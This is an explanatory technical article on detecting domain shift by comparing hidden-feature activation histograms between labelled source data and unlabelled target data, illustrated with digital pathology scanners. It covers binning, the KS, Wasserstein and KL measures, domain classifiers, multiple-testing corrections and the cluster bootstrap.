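# Comparing hidden-feature activations on labelled source data and unlabelled target data to diagnose domain shift

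## Domain shift, hidden features and missing target labels

Domain shift is a difference in distribution between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is used on. It often makes the model less accurate, and often nobody can measure by how much because the new data have no labels. A partial remedy is to run both sets of data through the model, record how strongly each hidden feature activates, and compare the results.

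To find out whether a cancer has spread, pathologists examine thin, stained slices of lymph node on glass slides, which can be scanned into very large digital images. In *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks to classify patches of these images as tumour or non-tumour, using slides from a single scanner. On slides from two other scanners, the accuracy of the plainest versions fell by 21.7 percentage points on average. The researchers could measure this drop because their slides, from the public CAMELYON17 collection, are labelled for every scanner. A hospital that acquires such a classifier and owns a different scanner has plenty of slides but no labels, so it cannot measure the drop this way. The labelled slides from the first scanner are the source data, and the hospital's unlabelled slides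 are the target data.

### Features, activations and the readout

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A feature is one entry in such a list, and its activation is its value for a particular input. The simplest feature is the output of a single neuron, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers passed through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images in 2019, the natural unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and gives high values where the local pattern matches its weights. Each filter produces a map of values, so Stacke and colleagues averaged each map to get one number per filter per patch. More recent work often uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a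 layer's activations as a longer list in which few entries are active at once. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to expand the 768 numbers that a pathology model gives for each patch into 3,840 latents.

Any choice of unit gives a table with one row per input and one column per feature. The comparison uses two such tables, one from source data and one from target data.

The part of the model that turns features into an output is the readout. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, write the whole model as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ extracts a list of features $z$ and $h$ is the readout. Very often $h$ is linear, so that the score for class $k$ is

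$$a_k = b_k + \sum_d w_{kd}\, z_d .$$

If feature $d$ rises by $\delta$ on every input and nothing else changes, the score rises by $w_{kd}\,\delta$. A feature with a weight near zero can therefore change a lot with little effect on the score. The networks of Stacke and colleagues had two fully connected layers after the last filters, so a filter's effect on the output was less direct.

A histogram of one column of the table estimates that column's marginal distribution. The joint distribution describes all the columns, including how they vary together. Suppose two features are each 0 on half the patches and 1 on the other half, in both the source and target data. Suppose also that they are always equal on source data but never equal on target data. All four histograms are identical, but a readout that adds the two features gives 0 or 2 on source data and always 1 on target data.

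Marginal histograms are used mostly because they are much smaller than a joint histogram. With ten bins per feature, marginal histograms for 3,840 features take 38,400 numbers, while a joint histogram would need $10^{3840}$ cells, far more than any dataset could fill. Eastwood and colleagues store only marginals for this reason.

### Kinds of shift

Domain shift in general means that the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of the input $X$ and its label $Y$ differs between source and target. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*. The joint distribution factors as $P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$ or as $P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and most of the standard vocabulary is based on which factor has changed.

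| Kind of shift | What changes and what stays | In the scanner case |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ changes, $P(Y \mid X)$ stays | The new scanner gives the same tissue another tint, and a pathologist would still label every image the same way. |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ changes, $P(X \mid Y)$ stays | The new hospital has an identical scanner but sicker patients: more patches contain tumour, and tumour looks as it did before. |
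| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ changes | The new hospital's pathologists count as tumour some tiny clusters of cells that the first hospital's pathologists ignored. |
| Measurement shift | The recording changes, the tissue does not, and recovering the original features restores performance | The new scanner brightens every slide, and adjusting the network's early layers brings the old activations back. |

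Medical imaging has its own names for several kinds of domain shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses "prevalence shift" for a change in class proportions, "annotation shift" for a change in the labelling rule, and "acquisition shift" for a change in the scanner or protocol.

Measurement shift overlaps with the other rows because it is defined by how a shift could be undone. A change of scanner is also the usual example of covariate shift. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) illustrates covariate shift with the same tissue slides on two scanners. However, the assumption that makes covariate shift tractable also requires that every input that can occur in the target can occur in the source, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues,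 2022) explains. A new scanner may well produce tints that the old one never did. The pathologist's rule then still holds for the new images, but the source data contain no evidence about what the network does with them.

Real transfers also tend to change several things at once. In CAMELYON17, the two unfamiliar scanners were each used at only one medical centre, so the staining and the patients changed along with the scanner.

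### What the target data lack

On source data one can compute almost anything: the accuracy of the model, its errors on each class, and a separate histogram of every feature for tumour patches and for normal ones. On target data one has the inputs, the activations and the model's predictions. The activations come pooled over classes whose proportions nobody knows. For a feature $z$, what one sees is

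$$p_T(z) = \sum_y P_T(y)\; p_T(z \mid y),$$

and neither the weights $P_T(y)$ nor the separate curves $p_T(z \mid y)$ are visible.

A feature might average 2 on normal patches and 6 on tumour patches, giving an overall average of 4 on source data with equal numbers of each. If its average on the target data is 5, three quarters of the patches may now be tumour, with the feature working exactly as before. Alternatively, the mix may be the same and the new scanner may add 1 to every activation. The full histogram can help distinguish these explanations if the two classes form separate peaks, because a change in the mix alters the peaks' heights, while the scanner effect shifts their positions. It may not help if the classes overlap heavily.

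Predicted classes are not a reliable substitute for the missing target labels, because the predictions may be wrong on the target data. If the new scanner causes the network to classify normal tissue as tumour, sorting patches by predicted class will put a good deal of normal tissue in the "tumour" histogram.

Better methods alone cannot remove the difficulty. Garg and colleagues prove that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if one's assumptions, together with the full source distribution and the distribution of target inputs, single out one labelling rule $P_T(Y \mid X)$. Without assumptions, the two distributions never do this. The following example is theirs, with numbers added. Suppose each patch is reduced to one number, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean −1 for normal tissue or +1 for tumour, and suppose 10% of source patches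 are tumour. The best cut-off for this mixture is about 1.1, and it misclassifies 7% of source patches. The histogram of the target numbers is an exact half-and-half mix of the same two curves.

One explanation is label shift, in which half the patches are now tumour. The classifier was trained on data with few tumour patches, so it would misclassify about 28% of all patches. The other explanation is covariate shift, in which high numbers have become more common but a patch with any given number is as likely to be tumour as before. The error would then be about 14%. Both explanations predict exactly the same distribution of unlabelled patches, so collecting more unlabelled data cannot show which is correct.

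*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts from the point that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs place no restriction on the target's labelling rule. Hidden features do not change this, because a network computes them from the input alone, so they hold no more information about the target labels than the input does. Outside knowledge can help identify the kind of shift, for instance knowing that the hospital has a new scanner and the same patients as last year. If one knows that the shift is pure covariate shift, one can estimate target accuracy by reweighting each source example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. If one knows it is pure label shift, the weights are $P_T(y)/P_S(y)$, which can be estimated without target labels.

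### Three questions that are easy to run together

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months, then 5% in January. The classifier is fixed, so its inputs must have changed. We cannot tell from the flag rate alone whether the cause is an epidemic or, say, a new X-ray machine, or whether the classifier is still accurate. Even if the cause is an epidemic, Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate it in doubtful cases.

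Checking whether the representation has shifted between source and target data requires no labels, and in current pathology models it usually has. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large, publicly available models and found that their features predict the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that in one such model, H-Optimus-0, the feature distribution mostly changes position from scanner to scanner and keeps much the same shape.

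The right correction depends on the cause of the shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) notes that a light recalibration of the outputs often corrects label shift but can make performance drastically worse when the real cause is covariate shift. A drop in accuracy is not enough to identify the cause. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a model that recognises how a laboratory preserved a piece of tissue. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from its home scanner, 81% on another model by the same maker, and 56% and 50% on scanners from two other makers. The paper treats this drop as a scanner effect, and it looks like one, but the two worst results also came from two different hospitals, which may have contributed.

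Predictions can still be right when the features have moved. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same prostate slides on three machines and found that most slides received the same cancer grade each time. One of the graders used Virchow2, a large pathology model, and its agreement across scanners averaged 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the scanner does affect Virchow2's features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used them to find the same spot of tissue among 256 candidates from another scanner, and the match was wrong about 15% of the time. The two studies used different slides and scanners, so this evidence is only suggestive.

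Performance can also drop without a matching change in the measured distance between domains. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) compared detectors of dividing cells trained on images from the test scanner with detectors trained on images from a different scanner. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cells and false alarms, was 0.683 with the same scanner and 0.325 with a different one. A standard measure of the distance between the domains did not reflect this drop.

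Whether a model is still right after a domain shift depends on what is measured. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a controlled study by Thiringer and colleagues of identical slides on different scanners. The models ranked cases about equally well on each scanner, but their predicted probabilities shifted. If a clinic orders a further test for every case above a fixed probability, that shift can change which patients get the test.

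### Datasets and single inputs

These comparisons are between two collections of data. Deciding whether a single slide is unlike anything in the training data is a different task, called out-of-distribution detection, and Stacke and colleagues state that their measure is not intended for it. The two tasks can give opposite results. If tumour patches go from 10% to 50% of the data, the histograms may change a great deal even though every patch is ordinary. Conversely, one ink-smeared slide among ten thousand clean ones will hardly change a histogram, though the model's prediction for that patient may be worthless.

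## How the activation histograms are built and compared

The comparison uses a trained model, and nothing in the model may change while the data pass through it. Fixing the weights is not always enough, because many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each feature and divide by its spread. These layers calculate both figures from the current batch of images during training and use stored values in normal use. If they stay in training mode, they standardise each batch of target images by that batch's own statistics, which removes much of the shift before it is measured.

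The last layer before the readout is the natural first choice because its activations are the readout's entire input. Stacke and colleagues used the last convolutional layer. Eastwood and colleagues also kept histograms of the final class scores. These scores combine many features, so their histograms also reflect how the features vary together. One pass through the network produces the activations of every layer, so recording several layers adds little computation.

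The source inputs should be ones the model did not train on. A network can respond differently to images it has fitted, and comparing training images with target images would include that difference in the measured domain shift. Stacke and colleagues define their measure against the training set, but they separated their test data by slide, so no slide had patches in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patch would be a mistake because two patches from one slide share the same stain and often much the same tissue.

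Source and target data also need identical preprocessing. The patches in that study were 96 pixels wide at 0.25 microns per pixel, so each covered 24 microns of tissue. If a hospital exported its slides at 0.5 microns per pixel, the same 96 pixels would cover 48 microns and every cell nucleus would look half as wide. Many features would shift because of the export setting alone. The measured shift therefore depends on both the model and its pipeline. Stacke and colleagues found large shifts in networks trained on unaltered images, and much smaller ones when they varied the colours during training or standardised the stains.

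Eastwood and colleagues insert a small counting layer into the trained network, run the source data through once, and save the counts in the same file as the weights. A hospital that receives the file can make the comparison without the source images, which privacy rules may prevent it from having.

### From a filter map to single numbers

The usual way to reduce a filter's map to a single number is to average it. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the formula as

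$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{j=1}^{w} \varphi_k(x)_{ij},$$

where $\varphi_k(x)_{ij}$ is the response of filter $k$ to image $x$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a map with $h$ rows and $w$ columns. Each image then adds one value to each filter's histogram.

The alternative is to treat every position in the map as a separate sample, as Aljundi and Tuytelaars (2016) do in *Lightweight Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Convolutional Filter Reconstruction*. They studied AlexNet, an image classifier whose first layer has 96 filters, each producing a 55 by 55 map, so one image gives 3,025 values per filter. This lets them estimate a histogram from very few target images. The adaptation method they built on these histograms began to help with one image and stopped improving at about ten. However, neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image, so 3,025 positions carry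 far less information than 3,025 separate images.

Averaging a filter's responses over each image loses how they vary between positions. Suppose a filter responds with 100 at one position in a hundred and 0 elsewhere on source images, but with 1 everywhere on target images. Every image averages 1, so the histograms of averages are identical, even though a strong local response has become a weak uniform one. Pooling the positions from all images instead loses which responses came from the same image. Suppose a filter responds with 1 on half of every source image and 0 on the rest, while on target images it responds with 1 everywhere in half the images and 0 everywhere in the others. Both pooled histograms are half zeros and half ones, but the averages are 0.5 for every source image and either 0 or 1 for target images.

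The network's design may determine whether to use each map's average or its values at individual positions. A ResNet, one of the most common image networks, averages every map just before the readout, so the readout uses those averages directly. In earlier layers, the positions of the activations affect later computation, so it can be worth making both histograms. The same choice arises in language models, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of positions.

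### Choosing the bins

Both datasets need the same bins, which should be set from the source data. If each dataset's bins are based on its own range, a feature whose target values are all exactly ten times its source values produces two identical histograms.

Target values can fall outside the source range, and these are often the most interesting ones because the later layers never received such values in training. Values below the source minimum and values above the maximum each need a separate count. NumPy's standard histogram function silently drops any value beyond the outermost edges. Even with the extra counts, a value just above the maximum and one a hundred times larger land in the same bin, so it helps to record the most extreme target value as well.

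If there are too few bins, a feature can change considerably within a bin without changing any count, but if there are too many, each bin holds only a handful of inputs and the counts vary widely by chance. Eastwood and colleagues use eight bins per feature, spaced evenly over the source range. With even spacing, a single extreme source value can stretch the range and leave nearly all the other values in one bin. Placing the edges so that each bin holds an equal share of the source data avoids this.

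Their bins are also soft, meaning that a value near an edge counts partly towards the bin on each side. They first rescale each activation $z$ by the source minimum and maximum, so that the source data run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - z_{\min}}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}}.$$

With $B$ bins there are $B-1$ edges $c_1, \dots, c_{B-1}$, spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The share of the value that goes to bin $b$ is

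$$u_b(z) = \frac{e^{s_b/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{B} e^{s_m/\tau}}, \qquad s_b = b\,\tilde z - \sum_{j<b} c_j .$$

The score $s_{b+1}$ exceeds $s_b$ by $\tilde z - c_b$, so the scores rise from bin to bin as long as the value lies above the next edge and fall after that. The bin that contains the value therefore has the highest score. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the value's weight goes to other bins. Eastwood and colleagues set it to 0.01 in most experiments. At that setting, a value exactly on an edge counts half towards each of the two bins, a value past the edge by one hundredth of the source range gives about 73% of its weight to its own bin, and a value in the middle of a bin gives almost all of its weight to that bin. The histogram is the average of these weights over all inputs.

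The first bin edge is the source minimum and the last is the source maximum, so six of the eight bins cover the source range and the two end bins count values outside it.

The bins are soft so that the counts change smoothly when an activation changes. Eastwood and colleagues can then use gradient descent to adjust a network until its histograms on target data match the stored ones, a method they call Feature Restoration. Ordinary bins work just as well for diagnosis alone.

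Either kind needs little storage, only $B \times D$ numbers for $D$ features, regardless of how many images went into the histograms. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, Eastwood and colleagues report sizes of 150 megabytes for the images, 49 for the model and 0.02 for the bin counts.

### The spike at zero

Many features are exactly zero on a large share of inputs, which produces a spike at zero in their histograms. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, causes this in single neurons and at single positions in a filter map. Averaging over a map mostly removes the spike, since the average is zero only if every position is. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep most latents at zero on any given input, so a typical latent may be active on a few percent of inputs or less.

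For such features it is better to report the firing rate, which is the share of inputs on which the feature is above zero, separately from the distribution of its strength on those inputs. The overall average is the firing rate times the average strength, and it can hide changes in both. Suppose a feature is active on 2% of source patches with an average strength of 5, and on 4% of target patches with an average strength of 2.5. The overall average is 0.10 on both sets, although the feature fires twice as often and half as strongly on the target. This might happen if a new background texture activated it weakly.

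An ordinary histogram of this latent looks almost unchanged too, because the bin containing zero holds at least 96% of the inputs in both datasets. In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) note that one could reasonably regard a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.4 as less significant than a fall from 0.1 to zero, and they construct measures that take relative size into account. For a sparse feature, the ratio of the two firing rates is a simple measure of this kind.

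When a feature's source minimum is zero, its spike at zero sits exactly on the first bin edge, so soft binning puts half of the spike in the bin meant for values below the source range. Counting zeros separately avoids this.

### Measuring the difference

Thousands of features are too many to compare by eye, so each pair of source and target histograms needs a number that measures how much they differ. For example, one feature's histograms might have four bins of width 1, covering activations from 0 to 4. The cumulative share for each bin is the proportion of inputs whose activations are at or below the top of that bin.

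| Activation | Source | Target | Source, cumulative | Target, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions $F_S$ and $F_T$:

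$$D_{KS} = \max_x |F_S(x) - F_T(x)|.$$

Here the KS statistic is 0.20. It always lies between 0 and 1 and has no units. It can be computed without bins, as *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles* (2024) explains, by counting the share of each sample below every observed value and taking the largest difference between the two shares. A histogram gives this difference only at the bin edges, so the true KS statistic may be somewhat higher.

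*VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI in physics, describes KS as most sensitive near the centre of the distributions and less so in the tails. If 2% of target values become enormous and the rest do not change, KS is at most 0.02. KS is also always small for rarely active features, because it cannot exceed the higher of the two firing rates. For the latent in the earlier example, it is at most 0.04. KS also does not measure how far apart the values are. It is 1 whenever all the target values lie above all the source values, whether they are slightly larger or a thousand times larger.

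The Wasserstein-1 distance does take account of distance. Imagine the source histogram as a pile of earth that someone has to reshape into the target histogram. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a standard Python function for the purpose, computes the cost of the cheapest way of doing so, where cost means the amount moved times how far it moves. For a single feature this equals the area between the two cumulative curves:

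$$W_1 = \int |F_S(x) - F_T(x)|\,dx .$$

In the example, the gaps are 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 over bins of width 1, so the distance is 0.50. When the two samples are the same size, a quicker way to compute the distance is to sort the raw activations in each sample, pair them in order, and average the absolute differences between pairs.

*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) states that the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the two averages. In the example the two are equal because the target curve never crosses the source curve, meaning that the whole distribution has moved one way. Placing each input at the middle of its bin gives averages of 1.25 and 1.75, so both the distance and the difference are 0.5. When the curves cross, the distance can be much larger than the difference in averages. Eastwood and colleagues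 compared clean photographs with copies corrupted by impulse noise (stray pixels of the wrong colour). They found that source histograms tended to have two peaks, which they interpret as "detected" and "not detected", while target histograms tended to have one peak and a similar average. In an extreme version, half the source values are 0 and half are 4, and every target value is 2. Both averages are 2, so comparing averages alone would miss the change, but the Wasserstein distance is 2 and KS is 0.5.

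The distance is very sensitive to tails. If 2% of target values each rise by 100, the distance grows by 2. But it hardly responds to fine ripples, because no mass has to move far. The same paper compares a flat distribution between 0 and 1 with one that has $k$ small waves on top, and shows that the distance shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. With ten waves it is about 0.016.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the histograms bin by bin. If $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the source and target shares in bin $b$, then

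$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_b p_b \log\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

The result is in nats when the logarithm is natural. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so in the example, source relative to target gives 0.124 and target relative to source gives 0.139. Aljundi and Tuytelaars use the second direction, which measures the information lost when encoding the target data with the source distribution. Eastwood and colleagues use the symmetric KL divergence, the mean of both directions, which is about 0.13 nats here.

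KL depends on ratios, so it can detect a change in a rare bin that would hardly affect KS. It does not depend on the order of the bins, so swapping the second and fourth bins in both histograms leaves it unchanged, and it is the same whether the extra target values are next to the old ones or far away. With bins narrow enough to follow the ten waves above, the divergence of the wavy distribution from the flat one is about 0.31 nats, and making the waves finer does not reduce it.

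Empty bins are the main practical difficulty. If a bin holds some target data but no source data, the divergence of target from source is infinite. With ordinary bins, this happens whenever a target value falls outside the source range. The common remedy is to add a tiny amount to every bin, but the result then depends on that amount. Suppose 1% of target values fall in a bin with no source values. Giving the source a share of one in a thousand there makes the bin contribute 0.023 nats, while a share of one in a billion makes it contribute 0.161, seven times as much. Eastwood and colleagues' soft bins reduce the problem, since the smallest and largest source values sit on the outer edges and put half their weight outside. But the share of source weight outside the range is still arbitrary, and it depends on the number of source inputs. It is clearer to report the share of target values outside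 the source range separately.

### What happens when the units change

Multiplying every activation by ten, in both source and target data, makes the source range ten times wider. The bins widen by the same factor, so each holds the same share of inputs as before.

| Measure | Original activations | All activations times ten |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Wasserstein-1 divided by source standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.56 |
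| Symmetric KL | 0.13 nats | 0.13 nats |

Rescaling a feature's activations changes only the plain Wasserstein distance. Real networks can easily differ by such a rescaling. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases leading into a layer by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes every Wasserstein distance in that layer ten times larger. A distance of 5.0 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how much the feature normally varies.

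Dividing by the source standard deviation, about 0.89 in this example, puts features on a common scale. This works badly for features that are nearly always zero on source data, because their standard deviation is zero or close to it. For those features, the firing rate and the strength when active are more informative.

### One number for a layer

Stacke and colleagues condense a layer into what they call the representation shift, which is the average Wasserstein distance over its $L$ filters:

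$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_1\big(p_{S,i},\, p_{T,i}\big),$$

where $p_{S,i}$ and $p_{T,i}$ are the distributions of filter $i$'s average response on source and target data. They proposed it as a simple first check on whether a trained model can handle data from, say, a new scanner. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a 2020 version by the same group that gives one value for each layer and replaces the Wasserstein distance with KL or KS in some experiments.

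The average $R$ does not show how the shift is distributed across filters. In a layer with 100 filters, $R$ is 0.1 if every filter shifts by 0.1, and also if one filter shifts by 10 and the rest do not change. The first case might be a faint overall tint. In the second, one filter may have stopped working, and if the readout relies on it, the predictions may go badly wrong. Features with large units also dominate the average, so if one filter ranges up to 1,000 and the others up to 1, $R$ mostly measures the shift in that one filter. Because distances are never negative, $R$ also does not show whether features rose or fell. $R$ is still useful as a first figure, but the individual distances are worth keeping, sorted from largest to smallest.

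### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

A different approach is to ask how well a classifier can distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use a measure of this kind called the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence. For a family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers $\eta$ that each output 0 or 1, it is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}} = 2 \sup_{\eta \in \mathcal{H}} \big|P_S(\eta = 1) - P_T(\eta = 1)\big| .$$

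The supremum is, in effect, the largest difference that any classifier in the family achieves between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs it marks as 1. Finding the best classifier exactly is usually too hard, so Ganin and colleagues estimate the divergence by training one. They label source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, train on part of the data, and measure the error rate $\varepsilon$ on the rest. The estimate is

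$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

The estimated divergence rises as the classifier's error $\varepsilon$ falls, from 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin toss ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) to 2 when it makes no mistakes.

For a single feature, this is closely related to KS. Kifer and colleagues show that their more general distance, when restricted to sets of the form "all values below $x$", becomes the KS statistic, apart from the factor of 2 in their definition. The same relation holds for a classifier with one cut-off. In the four-bin example, the rule "target if the activation is above 1" misclassifies 50% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. With equal numbers of each, the error and the estimate are both 0.40, so the estimate is twice the KS of 0.20.

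The formula assumes equal numbers of source and target inputs. With 9,000 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, a classifier that labels every input "source" has an error of 0.1, so the formula gives 1.6 even if the two distributions are identical. Averaging the error rates on source and target corrects this. The same classifier is wrong on 0% of source inputs and 100% of target inputs, so its average error is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.

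A classifier has the advantage of being able to use many features at once. In the earlier example, two features, each 0 or 1, are always equal on source data and never equal on target data, so every measure based on single histograms is exactly zero. A linear classifier given both features can reach an error of 0.25, for an estimate of 1, and a more flexible one can separate the domains perfectly, for an estimate of 2. The estimate therefore depends on the type of classifier as well as the data. Ganin and colleagues use both linear classifiers and small neural networks.

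A classifier trained on a whole layer gives one figure for the layer and does not directly identify which features changed. Aljundi and Tuytelaars instead train a separate linear classifier for each filter. Each classifier receives the filter's full map of 3,025 values for each image, so it can use the pattern of responses across the image, which both kinds of histogram discard.

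## Telling a real difference from sampling noise

Two samples from the same distribution almost never produce identical histograms. If a hospital randomly split one week's slides into two halves, every feature's activations would differ somewhat between the halves. Before treating a difference between source and target activations as domain shift, one needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

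Sampling noise alone gives two samples of 100 values from the same bell curve an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.18 standard deviations, and with 1,000 values each the average is still about 0.06. Averaging the distances over a layer's features does not remove this noise, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel. A representation shift of 0.18, in units of each feature's standard deviation, may therefore be only noise if it was measured with 100 inputs from each domain.

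### Testing one feature

A two-sample test starts by assuming that the source and target activations come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant.

The KS statistic is convenient here because its p-value depends only on the gap and the two sample sizes, whatever the shape of the histogram, as long as the activations are continuous and the inputs independent. With $n$ source inputs and $m$ target inputs, a gap $D$ is significant at level $\alpha$ when, approximately,

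$$D > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}} .$$

At the 5% level, the first factor is 1.36. With 100 inputs per side, the KS must exceed 0.19 to be significant, so a feature with a KS of 0.20 barely passes, with a p-value of about 0.04. With 1,000 inputs per side, the threshold falls to 0.06, and a KS of 0.20 is almost certainly not sampling noise.

The threshold depends mostly on the size of the smaller sample. If a hospital has 100 target images, increasing the number of source images from 100 to 100,000 lowers the threshold only from 0.19 to 0.14.

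The Wasserstein distance has no such general formula, but a permutation test works for any distance. The test pools the activations, then randomly reassigns them to "source" and "target" and recomputes the distance several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

### Testing hundreds of features

The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features. If none of them has shifted, testing each one at the 5% level will flag about 26 on average, so a list of 26 flagged features is no evidence of a shift. The number of false alarms can also vary widely, because many features respond to overlapping patterns and tend to be flagged together. One comparison might flag five features and the next ninety.

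The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 512 features, a feature's difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/512, or about 0.0001. The chance of one or more false alarms in the whole layer is then at most 5%, however strongly the features are correlated.

| Inputs per side | KS gap needed, one feature tested | KS gap needed, 512 features tested |
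|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Dividing the significance level by 512 raises the required gap less than it might seem, because the gap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features tested. With 1,000 inputs from each domain, testing the 3,840 latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of 512 features raises the required gap only from 0.100 to 0.109.

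The main problem with sparse latents is that their KS statistics are small. With 1,000 inputs per side, a latent that is active on 2% of source inputs and 4% of target inputs cannot reach significance on the KS test. If its KS statistic is 0.02, the test needs about 25,000 inputs per side. A direct test of the two firing rates, at the same corrected significance level, needs only about 2,200.

Bonferroni may be stricter than necessary for someone who wants a list of features to inspect and can tolerate a few false entries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below 0.05 times its rank divided by 512, and keeps every feature up to that point. On average, at most 5% of the entries are false if the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way.

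The number of significant features depends heavily on how much data one has. With 100,000 inputs per side, a gap just over 0.01 is significant, even though the cumulative shares differ by about one percentage point at most. With 100 inputs per side, a gap of 0.30 is not significant. If one hospital has 40 significant features and another has 400, the second may simply have sent more slides. Any report of the results therefore needs separate columns for significance and the size of the gap.

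For this reason, Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, use the distance only to measure the size of a shift. Small distances can still matter. In their simulations of a road junction in Utah, a distance of only 0.02 between training and test traffic could raise travel times by about 50% under an AI traffic-light controller. That distance was measured on the controller's inputs, not its hidden features, and there is no reason to expect the same figure to matter for another model.

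### Patches from one slide are not independent

All the thresholds above assume independent inputs, but patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, so the thousandth patch adds far less information than the first.

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), researchers extracted 203,226 patches from 143 slides, but they treated 143 as the independent sample size when they calculated the uncertainty of their results. For the average of a feature, a standard formula gives the effective sample size:

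$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of patches, $k$ the number per slide, and $\rho$ the correlation between two patches from the same slide. Here $k$ is about 1,421. Even with a modest correlation of 0.1, the 203,226 patches are worth only about 1,400 independent ones. If the target collection were the same size, the KS gap needed across 512 features would be about 0.08, where the raw patch count suggests 0.007. Any gap between those two figures would look significant without being so.

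The same thing happens with tokens from one document. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compared fiction by men and women in the British National Corpus. The name "Matilda" appeared 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gave a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 of the men's uses came from a single text, and when the researchers resampled whole texts, the p-value was 0.78. A language-model latent that responds to this name would produce the same false alarm if one treated each token as an independent draw.

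Resampling whole slides or documents corrects for this. The analyst draws slides at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original collection, keeping every patch from each slide and counting repeated slides each time they are drawn. The analyst then rebuilds the histograms and recomputes the distance. Repeating this a thousand times or more shows how much the distance depends on which slides were in the collection. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes this procedure, called the cluster bootstrap, and a hierarchical version that also redraws the observations within each subject.

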